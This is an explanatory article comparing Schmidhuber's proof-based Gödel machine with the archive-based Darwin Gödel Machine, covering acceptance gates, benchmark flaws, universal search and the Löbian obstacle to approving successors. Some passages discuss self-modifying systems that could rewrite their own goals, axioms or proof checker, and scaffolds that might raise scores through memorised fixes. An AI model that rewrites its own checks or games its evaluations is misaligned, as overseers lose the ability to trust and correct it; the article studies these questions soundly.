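# Open-ended evolutionary search as an alternative to proof-based self-improvement in AI systems

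## What must a self-improving system decide before it keeps a change?

A self-improving AI system changes its own code, prompts, tools or training procedure and then runs in the changed form. Each change is called a self-modification. The idea goes back at least to the mid-1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Parts of the idea have since become ordinary engineering research because language models can write software.

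A self-improving system needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep, since a rewrite can damage a working program as easily as improve it. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, keeps a rewrite only after proving mathematically that it is useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a working system from 2025, tests each rewrite on programming tasks and stores the resulting versions in a growing archive, then picks versions from the archive to modify next. The idea of keeping an archive comes from evolutionary algorithms and research on open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new and useful things without converging on one final solution.

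### The loop

Systems of both kinds repeat three steps: propose a change, judge it, then keep or discard it. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, survey recent methods and write one round of the loop as

Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

where Aₜ is the system at round t. The function P produces a candidate version. F attaches feedback to the candidate, such as a test result, a score or a written critique. R takes the current system and the candidate with its feedback, and returns the version that the next round will use. That next round runs P on Aₜ₊₁, so a change kept now can affect which changes the system proposes later.

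In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started their experiments from a coding agent with two tools. One ran shell commands. The other could view and edit only whole files, so changing a single line meant writing out the entire file again. The search later produced an editing tool that could show a chosen range of lines and replace one string with another. String replacement fails if the model gets one character of the old text wrong, and it can change the wrong place if the text occurs twice. A human programmer might accept the new tool on sight and miss these problems. Zhang and colleagues report that different implementations of finer-grained editing performed very differently, and they argue more generally that a tool's value depends on the model's training and on the tasks.

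The agent reads, reasons and writes code using a foundation model, a large pretrained model such as a language model. The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, is the code, prompts and tools around the model that turn it into an agent. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, which they split into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The new editing tool changes Σ but not θ.

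The incumbent is the version of the system currently in use, and the gate (also called the "promotion rule" or "acceptance criterion") is the rule for accepting or rejecting a proposed change to it. The gate is ultimately meant to judge changes by the utility function, a formal rule that assigns a number to how well a system does. For a coding agent, a natural utility function is the share of all relevant programming tasks that it would solve.

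Nobody can run an agent on all relevant tasks, so a gate that uses tests to accept or reject changes relies on an estimate. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, write this as r(c) = u(c) + e(c), where r is the measured score of a candidate c, u is its true utility and e is the error. A false acceptance occurs when the gate accepts a candidate because of its r although its u is no higher than the incumbent's. In a hypothetical example, the incumbent solves 18 of 60 test tasks and a version with a new tool solves 20. If every task were an independent draw with a 30% chance of success, an unchanged agent's count would vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 3.5 tasks, so two extra successes are weak evidence that the tool helps.

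### Evidence and retention

Designing a self-improving system involves two choices that are easy to confuse, what evidence to require before accepting a change and which versions to keep. The system might require a formal proof that the change raises expected utility, a statistical test showing that the gain exceeds what chance would plausibly produce, or just a higher raw benchmark score. It can keep a single current version, which each accepted change overwrites, or an archive of earlier versions, any of which may become the parent of a new one.

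Zhou and colleagues' taxonomy has separate dimensions for the evidence used to accept a change (the "acceptance criterion") and for how versions descend from one another (the "topology"). The topology can be a chain, where each version replaces the last; a tree, where old versions can branch again; or a graph, where a new version can draw on several lineages at once.

| Standard of evidence | Retains one incumbent | Retains an archive |
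|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Gödel machine | |
| Statistical test | Statistical gate | |
| Raw benchmark score | Hill-climbing agent | Darwin Gödel Machine |

A system could combine any of these standards of evidence with either an archive or a single incumbent. For example, a statistical test could govern entry to an archive as well as the replacement of an incumbent. The Darwin Gödel Machine differs from the Gödel machine in both respects, since it uses scores instead of proofs and keeps an archive instead of a single incumbent. If it beats a hill-climbing agent that uses the same scores, that is evidence about archives, but it doesn't show how much the system loses by giving up proofs.

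A system with an archive can also use the score to choose parents rather than to decide which versions to keep. Zhang and colleagues keep any new version that compiles and can still edit a codebase, and its benchmark score then affects how often the system picks it as a parent. A clumsy editing tool wastes some trials in such a system. But in a single lineage, where each version descends from the one before it and the search never returns to an earlier one, every later version builds on a clumsy tool once it is accepted.

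Most current systems fall at the bottom of the table on the evidence axis. Chen and colleagues coded 90 studies whose authors describe their systems as recursively self-improving, and found that 17 (19%) had a gate that allows for noise. That count is generous because it includes gates that only repeat the evaluation to steady the score.

Hill climbing is a search method that keeps one current solution and replaces it only with a variant that scores better. It gets stuck at a local optimum, a version that no single available edit improves, even when a much better version is only a few edits away. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent whose web search tool keeps failing while its logs omit the request parameters. The agent edits its logging code to record them. The web search still fails, so the score doesn't change, but on the next run the agent sees from the logs that the tool does not accept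 its date format, and fixes it. Ecdysis, one of the systems they cite, keeps a candidate only if its overall training score exceeds that of the current version. That rule would discard the logging edit before the repair could build on it. Such an edit produces a stepping stone, a version that may score poorly itself but makes a later, better version reachable.

The system in this example has two problems. It keeps only one version, and it judges changes only by immediate task scores. Ren and colleagues describe the Gödel machine as requiring a proof about expected cumulative future reward that accounts for later self-modifications. It could therefore, in principle, accept the logging edit while keeping only one version. A benchmark run on the current version does not predict that future reward. Zhang and colleagues keep an archive because a system that relies on empirical evidence may settle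 in a local optimum, and stored versions offer other ways forward.

### What the benchmarks measure

The raw scores in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments come from two public sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues, mostly small, from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. In the procedure described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent receives the issue text and the project's code, and must edit the files to resolve the problem. It never sees the tests that grade the edit. Some tests fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass before and after a correct fix, so they catch edits that break something else. In one task, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test checks that the function returns the right result after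 the edit. An issue counts as resolved only if all the tests pass, and the score is the percentage of issues resolved.

SWE-bench Verified is named for a screening in which 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three developers per task, and discarded those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI later audited 138 of the remaining tasks, which its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found material flaws that the screening had missed in 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). One test, for example, imports a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so many correct solutions fail. All the frontier models that OpenAI probed could also reproduce the original human fix or specific details of the task text for some problems, which means those problems were in their training data.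 OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

These faults probably do less harm inside a self-improvement loop than on a public ranking of models. The current version and the candidate usually use the same model, so both can draw on the same memorised fixes, and the flawed tests penalise both. Still, a new scaffold might score higher by drawing out more of those fixes, which the score alone would not distinguish from better engineering.

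Polyglot consists of 225 of the hardest exercises from Exercism, a website that teaches programming, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. It began as the test suite of the coding assistant Aider. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model gets two attempts at each exercise and sees the unit-test results if the first one fails. Zhang and colleagues allowed a single attempt and never showed the agent the test results, so their percentages are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard. A Polyglot exercise mostly involves writing a solution from scratch in one file, while a SWE-bench issue may require changes across several existing files, so a finer editing tool would probably matter more on SWE-bench.

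### How much of the "self" changes

The language model's weights in the running example do not change, however many tools the agent writes. This is usual among agents that rewrite their own code, but not across the whole field. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers. They counted 393 on improvement during deployment, the category that includes scaffold editing, and 340 on systems that train on data or rewards they generate themselves.

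Researchers often prefer changing scaffolds to retraining models, largely because training a foundation model takes so much computation. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this out for that reason. Scaffold edits are also faster and easier to reverse than weight updates, as Ren and colleagues note, which matters in a loop that discards many of its proposals. Changing the scaffold alone can still improve performance substantially. OpenAI's 2024 post reports that GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, range from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with the best one.

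Freezing the model narrows what "self-improvement" can mean. The same weights write every modification, so any gain in the ability to improve has to come through the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues argue that it can, because modifying a codebase is itself a coding task, so an agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks should also be better at modifying itself. They call this a key assumption. They also did not let the agent change the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite every component of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

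Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Zhou and colleagues require a system to modify itself, retain the changes, and use the updated version both for later tasks and for further self-modification. A scaffold-editing agent can meet that test. An older, stricter usage, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of the 2000s, reserves the term for improvement in the ability to improve, as distinct from better task performance. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly hold, in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a different survey with the same main title as Zhou and colleagues', that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursion.

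The stricter claim is much harder to support. Chen, Zhu and Zheng separate product claims, that the final system is better than the first, from process claims about the loop itself. To show that the improver has become better, an experimenter has to run an earlier and a later improver from the same starting system on the same budget and compare what they produce. In their census, 4 of the 26 studies that claim a better improver made this comparison.

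Chen, Wang and Qu base their main distinction on the test a change must pass to be kept. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed standard outside the system. By that definition the Darwin Gödel Machine is bounded, since people chose its benchmarks and the agent cannot alter them. Its claim to open-endedness rests on its use of an archive to explore. Most current work has the same limit. According to *AI4AI Survey* (2026), AI systems increasingly excel at planning, coding and running experiments, but humans still largely determine the goals and evaluation criteria.

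## How does a Gödel machine decide to rewrite itself?

The designers of a Gödel machine choose its goal, just as the designers of a coding agent choose its benchmarks. But they store the goal, and the rule for accepting changes, in software that the machine can rewrite. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) defines the machine as a computer that runs only once, for T steps, or "cycles", where T may be unknown in advance. Its memory at cycle t is a string of bits, s(t). A fixed rule in the hardware computes the next string from s(t) and the state of the environment, Env(t).

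### The initial program

The software occupies a part of memory named p. Its first version, p(1), contains two programs that run side by side. The problem solver reads inputs from the environment, including rewards, and writes outputs, such as commands to a robot. It can be any existing method, even a mediocre one. The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite p and a proof that running this program is worthwhile. The rewriting program may replace everything in p, but it cannot alter the clock or the inputs, because the hardware reserves those parts of memory.

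The utility function settles what counts as worthwhile. Schmidhuber's standard choice is

u(s, Env) = Eμ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

where r(τ) is the reward that arrives at cycle τ, and Eμ is the expected value under μ, a probability distribution over the environment's possible responses. The designers need not know μ exactly, and can specify a set of distributions that contains it. In words, the utility of a state is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. The sum runs over the machine's own remaining cycles, so time spent on proof search counts as a cost, and a rewrite that prolongs the machine's life can gain from the extra reward. Designers could instead choose worst-case reward, or reward per unit of time, as long as they can write it as a formula.

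No test can measure this utility before the decision, because the machine would have to use up its only lifetime running a candidate to find out how much reward that candidate would collect. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues built learners with an empirical substitute, the success-story algorithm, which periodically undid self-modifications that had not led to a lasting rise in the rate of reward. Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older algorithm could only measure how useful past changes had been. The Gödel machine can verify a proof about future reward in a small fraction of its lifetime.

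### The axioms

A proof about future reward needs premises about the machine and its surroundings. The designers write these into p(1) as axioms, which Schmidhuber sorts into six groups.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How memory changes from one cycle to the next | The pointer to the next instruction goes up by 1 unless a certain bit calls for a jump |
| Reward | The value of inputs, and the costs of computing and acting | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits read 11 |
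| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | The current input always identifies the state of the environment |
| Uncertainty and strings | Probability theory, arithmetic and operations on bit strings | The standard axioms of probability |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at cycle 1 | Bits 7 to 9 read 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for u |

The initial-state axioms describe a memory that contains those same axioms. Schmidhuber explains that this self-reference is possible because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program, so p(1) can hold a complete description of itself. With that description and the hardware axioms, the machine can reason about what any program will do, including its own proof searcher.

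The searcher builds proofs with a few special instructions. One appends an axiom, another applies an inference rule to two earlier theorems and appends the result, and another deletes a theorem to free memory. No instruction can write an arbitrary formula into the proof, so the proof can't contain an invalid step.

An instruction named state2theorem turns an observation into a theorem. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine calls it at cycle 7,770,000 to read bits 6 to 9 and obtains the theorem that those bits were 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. The machine spends the 5,555 cycles reading the clock and making sure that the bits will not change while it reads them. Such theorems let the proof use the inputs received so far. They also let the machine establish a program's output by running it, which is sometimes quicker than deriving it. A Gödel machine can therefore use test results as premises,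 but it still needs axioms that connect those results to future reward.

### The target theorem

The candidate rewrite is a program called switchprog. A proof-writing program can place any code it has produced there, and then has to prove a formula of one particular form, the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. If it is 1 at cycle t₁, the machine runs switchprog. The sign ⊕ means that the bit takes the stated value and the rest of the memory is unchanged. The left side is therefore the expected reward if the machine runs switchprog at t₁, and the right side is the expected reward if it leaves p unchanged at t₁ and keeps running, which includes searching for other rewrites.

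The theorem has to concern a future cycle because checking and switching take time. The gate is an instruction called check(), which works as follows:

1. It tests whether the last theorem in the proof has the form of the target theorem.
2. It tests whether enough time remains to set the switchbit before t₁. If not, it exits and the search goes on.
3. It sets the switchbit to 1. No other instruction can do this.
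4. It reads the clock until t₁ has passed, then hands control to switchprog.

The rewrite that follows can be as small as a new ratio for dividing time between the problem solver and the proof searcher, or it can replace p entirely.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem rules out, in a specific sense, the local optima that can trap hill climbing, even though the machine evaluates one candidate at a time. The theorem applies to any utility function that a formula can express, provided the axioms are consistent. Under these conditions, whenever the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved the target theorem, running it has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later.

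The proof is short. At t₁ the machine either runs the current switchprog or keeps searching. The value of continuing to search already includes every switchprog that the searcher might find later, possibly infinitely many, and the time needed to find them. If waiting for one of those were better, the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber concludes that the machine could not have proved it.

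Suppose the current program would collect 500 units of reward over the rest of its life if it never changed. Rewrite A would collect 700 but delete the proof searcher. The axioms imply that the searcher, if kept, will soon find rewrite B, which would bring the total to 900 even after the delay. The Gödel machine has to compare A's 700 with this 900, so it cannot prove the target theorem for A, even though A would collect more than the unchanged program. If A kept the searcher and helped it find B sooner, the reward from B would also count toward A's total, and the machine could prove the theorem for A.

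The theorem follows quickly because the target theorem already contains its conclusion. Proving the target theorem is the hard part, because each proof must somehow account for everything the searcher might find later.

"Optimal" here is relative to the axioms, their consistency, the utility function and the initial proof searcher. Inconsistent axioms imply every formula, so they would allow any rewrite. Consistent axioms can still lead to false conclusions about the real processor if they describe a slightly different one. Physical hardware also makes errors, and Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine would work with statements that hold only with some probability.

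The utility function can make strange rewrites optimal. Schmidhuber describes an environment that gives the most reward for repeating one action forever, as fast as possible. In that environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher.

The initial searcher determines what waiting is worth. If the searcher in the example were too slow to find B within the machine's lifetime, and would find nothing else, waiting would be worth only 500 and A would pass the test. Two machines with the same axioms and goal but different initial searchers could therefore make different rewrites, both globally optimal in the theorem's sense.

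The theorem also covers only the rewrites the machine makes and does not guarantee that the machine will find any. The machine ignores improvements it cannot prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because it proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else.

### A weaker theorem for urgent changes

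Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse, so it may accept changes that bring no gain. The optimality result then guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting.

Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify in general than total ones. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it should be easy to prove that it needs to leave now. It can decide the route and tomorrow's plans later.

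### Why one level is enough

Schmidhuber describes the Gödel machine as collapsing the "meta-levels" of self-improvement into one: the learning algorithm, the method for improving it, the method for improving that method, and so on. Utility counts all future reward, so a proof of the target theorem already accounts for how a rewrite affects every later one. The machine therefore needs no separate test of whether it has become better at improving itself.

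A switchprog might install a faster proof searcher with a bug that makes it accept invalid proofs. The new searcher would eventually approve harmful rewrites, and the lost reward would lower the left side of the target theorem. If that loss outweighs the gain from speed, a machine with true axioms cannot prove that switching is better. Schmidhuber (2009) uses this argument in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* to address the worry about destructive later changes. The argument requires the machine to reason about proofs its successor will find, but Löb's theorem limits how far a system can prove that statements provable in its own logic are true.

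The goal has the same protection. The machine uses its present utility function to judge any replacement, and by that standard it would do badly to adopt one that promises enormous rewards for nothing, because it would then pursue imaginary rewards. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that the text of the axioms also lies in the rewritable part of memory. The machine is physically able to change it, and the only safeguard is the requirement to prove that the change is useful. The rewards themselves are safer, since they come from outside and the program cannot overwrite them.

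### The proof searcher

Schmidhuber's searcher looks for proofs by running proof techniques, his term for programs that write proofs. Listing all proofs in order of length would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A short program, however, can write a long proof, much as a short loop can print a million lines. Schmidhuber's method is a version of universal search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in 1973.

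Each proof technique w is a program with a prior probability P(w). If the programming language has K instructions and w is l instructions long, a simple choice is P(w) = K⁻ˡ, which favours short programs. In each phase i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ. It gives each one up to 2ⁱP(w) steps and erases its temporary results before starting the next. Each new phase doubles the step limit for the earlier techniques and adds less probable ones. The searcher considers only programs whose code marks its own end. The probabilities of such programs add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps, apart from the erasing.

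In a language with 4 instructions, a technique of 10 instructions has a probability of 4⁻¹⁰, which equals 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The searcher first tries it in phase 20, for a single step, and restarts it in every later phase with twice the allowance. If the technique needs 1,024 steps to produce its proof, it finishes in phase 30, when the allowance reaches 2³⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ = 1,024 steps. By the end of that phase, the searcher has used up to 2 + 4 + … + 2³⁰ steps, or about 2 billion, half of them in phase 30. That is about 2 million steps for each step the successful technique needed.

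Schmidhuber proves that this search has an "optimal order of complexity". If some technique w can prove theorems of difficulty k in at most f(k) steps, the searcher needs at most a constant times f(k) steps, written O(f(k)). The constant is roughly 1/P(w) and does not depend on k. In the example, if a harder theorem took the technique a million steps, the searcher would need about 2 trillion, so the ratio stays near 2 million. O() notation omits constant factors, so by this measure the search is as good as already knowing which technique to run.

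The constant grows exponentially with the length of the technique. On a computer that executes a billion steps per second, the search in the example takes about 2 seconds. For techniques with the same running time, the search could take 26 days if the technique has 20 instructions and about 75,000 years if it has 30.

| Length of technique | Phase in which it finishes | Steps in all, at most | Time at a billion steps per second |
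|---|---|---|---|
| 10 instructions | 30 | 2³¹ | 2 seconds |
| 20 instructions | 50 | 2⁵¹ | 26 days |
| 30 instructions | 70 | 2⁷¹ | 75,000 years |

This slowdown is a general property of universal search. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) bound the search time at 2 to the power of the best solver's length in bits, times that solver's running time. Trevisan (2010) noted in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* that no universal search can make the slowdown polynomial in program length unless P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber compares the constant to the gap in an Olympic 100-metre final, where the last runner may be only a constant factor slower than the winner but is not consoled by that.

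Experience can reduce the constant. If the first rewrite keeps the searcher, the searcher can spend half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful technique and the other half on fresh ones. Schmidhuber tested this scheme on ordinary program search, not in a Gödel machine. In about 0.3 days on a personal computer, his system found a program that writes any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. Within a few more days, it found a program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. It reused part of the first solution, which made the search about 1,000 times faster. The new program solved every case up to 30 disks, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves. Schmidhuber had supplied some instructions suited to the puzzle and had chosen an easier first task with the same recursive structure.

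The machine can also replace its proof searcher once it can prove that switching to a faster one is worthwhile. Schmidhuber regards this as the main advance over two earlier algorithms by Marcus Hutter, HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l), whose proof searchers are fixed. By his account, those algorithms have slowdowns that are typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and that they can never remove. A Gödel machine could remove such slowdowns, but it has to use its original, slower searcher to find the first proof that a replacement is worthwhile.

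### Rewrites that are easy to prove

Some improvements may have short proofs, because the machine only has to show which side of the target theorem is larger, without calculating either side.

One of Schmidhuber's examples is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Suppose the machine has a billion cycles left, the subroutine would use a tenth of them, and installing the faster version takes 10,000 cycles. The rewrite saves about 50 million cycles. The proof has to show that the new subroutine gives the same results and that the saved time does no harm. It does not have to show which rewrites the old searcher would have found later, because the faster searcher can find the same ones sooner.

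In the other case, the initial problem solver is AIXI(t,l), a computable version of Hutter's theoretical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. Before it acts, AIXI(t,l) examines every proof up to some length L, looking for programs that provably do not overestimate their own future reward. This takes time proportional to L × 2ᴸ. The set-up time disappears in O() notation because it is constant, but every cycle that passes without reward still counts in u. Suppose that the environment gives the most reward to a machine that presses a lever repeatedly, and that a simple axiom describes this. A short proof then shows that the machine should abandon the set-up phase and start pressing.

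The designers have supplied most of the relevant knowledge in both cases. The lever axiom describes what a learner would otherwise have to discover, and whether two subroutines give the same results depends only on their code. The coding agent's new editing tool is a harder case because its value depends on how a language model responds to it, and nobody has axioms from which to derive that response.

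Schmidhuber ends the 2003 paper by asking which generally useful theorems designers should add to the axioms so that the initial searcher does not have to prove them from scratch. When he wrote *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, there were no practical implementations yet, and he thought they would probably require a careful choice of axioms and initial searcher. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink described building a Gödel machine as ongoing work.

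## Why has no proof-based self-improver worked in practice?

No published system has proved a target theorem about itself and then carried out the rewrite. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber made the most direct attempt in their 2012 paper, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, which developed a small programming language whose programs can inspect and replace their own code while it runs. A Gödel machine needs such a language because its proofs are about the code that is running. The paper did not produce a machine that found a useful rewrite.

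No proof-based self-improver has worked in practice, mainly because of three obstacles. Finding proofs takes a lot of computation. A system that accepts only proofs has trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way it does. And nobody has premises that would let a system prove, for example, that a language-model agent will solve more problems with a new editing tool. AI theorem provers have made proofs much easier to find since 2012, but they do little to remove the other two obstacles.

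### The cost of finding proofs

Schmidhuber's proof searcher favours short programs and has no other information about which are promising. In a language with 4 instructions, finding a proof technique of 20 instructions takes it about 2 trillion times as long as running that technique alone. A language model trained on existing proofs can replace this fixed preference. If the model assigned the same technique a probability of one in a thousand, the search would take only about 2,000 times as long as running the technique, plus the time needed to run the model.

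Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. So unless P = NP, no method can prove every theorem quickly. But a self-improving system only needs to prove the theorems relevant to its own rewrites.

By 2006, critics had told Schmidhuber that AI systems could not prove nontrivial theorems without human help at crucial points. He replied that important proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, already relied heavily on automated search. The critics' objection is no longer convincing. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* that in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports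 in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, a programming language for writing and verifying proofs.

Machine checking also means that nobody has to trust the author of a proof. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes a gate for self-modifying programs. A language model, a person or a search procedure submits a change with a proof, and a small trusted program called a kernel checks the proof. Amin's example modifies an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. One accepted change lets a number act as a function that multiplies its arguments, so (2 3 4) gives 24 and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

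The proofs in this example show that a change is a conservative extension (roughly, that programs that already worked behave as before), but not that multiplying in this way is useful. A Gödel machine would have to prove that its expected reward goes up, and a better prover can do this only if that conclusion follows from the axioms.

### Improvements that no proof can reach

A proof-based self-improver would miss some useful rewrites even with unlimited computing time. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system cannot prove every true statement if it is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. Schmidhuber accepts that his Gödel machine may therefore be unable to prove that a useful rewrite is useful, in which case it ignores the rewrite. For some environments and utility functions, the machine never proves that any rewrite is useful. A machine with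 limited time and memory also misses every rewrite whose proof requires more than it has.

Rice's theorem seems to rule out much more, because it shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given nontrivial property, such as sorting every list correctly. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited lifetime meets only a limited number of events.

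This reply is sound, but a finite check can still take too long to run. Comparing two programs on every 64-bit input would take about 585 years at a billion inputs per second. People usually avoid such checks by reasoning about the structure of the particular programs. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which only rules out a method that works for all programs.

Programmers usually don't insist on a proof that a change is useful. They try a new editing tool on some tasks and keep it if it seems to help. A Gödel machine can't do this unless its axioms connect the trial to future reward. Schmidhuber's broader defence is that humans "cannot do much either" if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness. That is true of humans who also require a proof, and it is a fair answer to worries about undecidability, but it doesn't justify making proof the only acceptable evidence.

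### Löb's theorem

A different limit appears when a system reasons about its own proofs. Let T be a formal theory strong enough for arithmetic, and let □φ stand for the statement "T proves φ". Someone who trusts T believes that □φ → φ holds for every φ, or in words, that whatever T proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 how little of this T itself can prove:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

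The formula □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. T can prove this formula only when it already proves φ, so a consistent T cannot prove it for every φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ amounts to the statement that T is consistent, and a consistent T cannot prove it.

The general case follows from this one. If T proves □φ → φ, then T with "not φ" added as an axiom proves that T does not prove φ. That is equivalent to the enlarged theory being consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's theorem, is inconsistent. Therefore "not φ" contradicts T, which means T proves φ.

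### Why a successor is hard to approve

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence of Löb's theorem for self-modifying systems in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work through it for an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent makes one observation and chooses one action, which may include rewriting itself. A fallback policy supplies a default action. An untrusted program, the suggester, can propose another action along with a proof in the formal system T that the proposed action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, or the default if it isn't.

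Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. Now suppose the agent considers installing a successor of the same design, perhaps with a better suggester. It can try to justify this in the following steps:

1. The successor's fallback policy would do at least as well as the agent's own. Whether this is true depends on the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent can prove it.
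2. Whatever the successor observes, it will either take its default action or find a proof in T that some other action is at least as good. The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
3. If T proves that the other action is at least as good, then it is at least as good.
4. The successor therefore does at least as well as its fallback policy, and so at least as well as the agent's.

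Step 3 has the form □φ → φ, and the agent needs it for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 3 only if it already proves that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default. That would make the default the worst possible policy, which is absurd. A consistent and sensible T therefore does not prove step 3, so the agent cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

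The agent could avoid step 3 if it knew which proof the successor would find, since it could then check that proof itself. But the agent would build a better successor in order to find proofs it has not found itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds that an agent able to predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, and calls this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents Fallenstein and Soares's paper *Vingean Reflection*, argues that models of self-improvement should therefore require the agent to reason abstractly about its successors.

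Adding the missing trust as an axiom can lead an agent to put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with the "procrastination paradox", in which an agent wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. If it trusts its own future reasoning, it can argue that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Waiting therefore seems safe, and because the agent repeats this argument at every step, it never presses the button.

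An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button instead. Its lack of self-trust protects it here, and any remedy for the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to let each successor use a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares start with T₀ = ZFC and form each theory Tₙ₊₁ by adding axioms to the effect that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, but the agent and its successors can make only seven such rewrites before they reach T₀. Starting with a stronger theory in the sequence allows more rewrites, but the number is always finite and fixed in advance.

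Fallenstein found a sequence of theories in which each theory Tₙ can trust the next one, Tₙ₊₁, so an agent that uses it can justify an indefinite series of rewrites. The trust extends only to statements that a computer could check case by case, such as "at every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by t". "Someone presses the button at some time" does not have this form, so the agent cannot use this trust to justify putting off pressing the button forever.

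Fallenstein and Soares show how to express a comparison of future utility in the required form. Their method applies if later rewards count for progressively less and all utilities and discount factors are computable rational numbers.

Only some of the other proposals avoid the paradox. According to the forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a construction called Marcello's Waterfall lets an agent trust itself but leads to endless procrastination. A modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids this. So does parametric polymorphism, which uses the fact that an agent and its successor act at different times.

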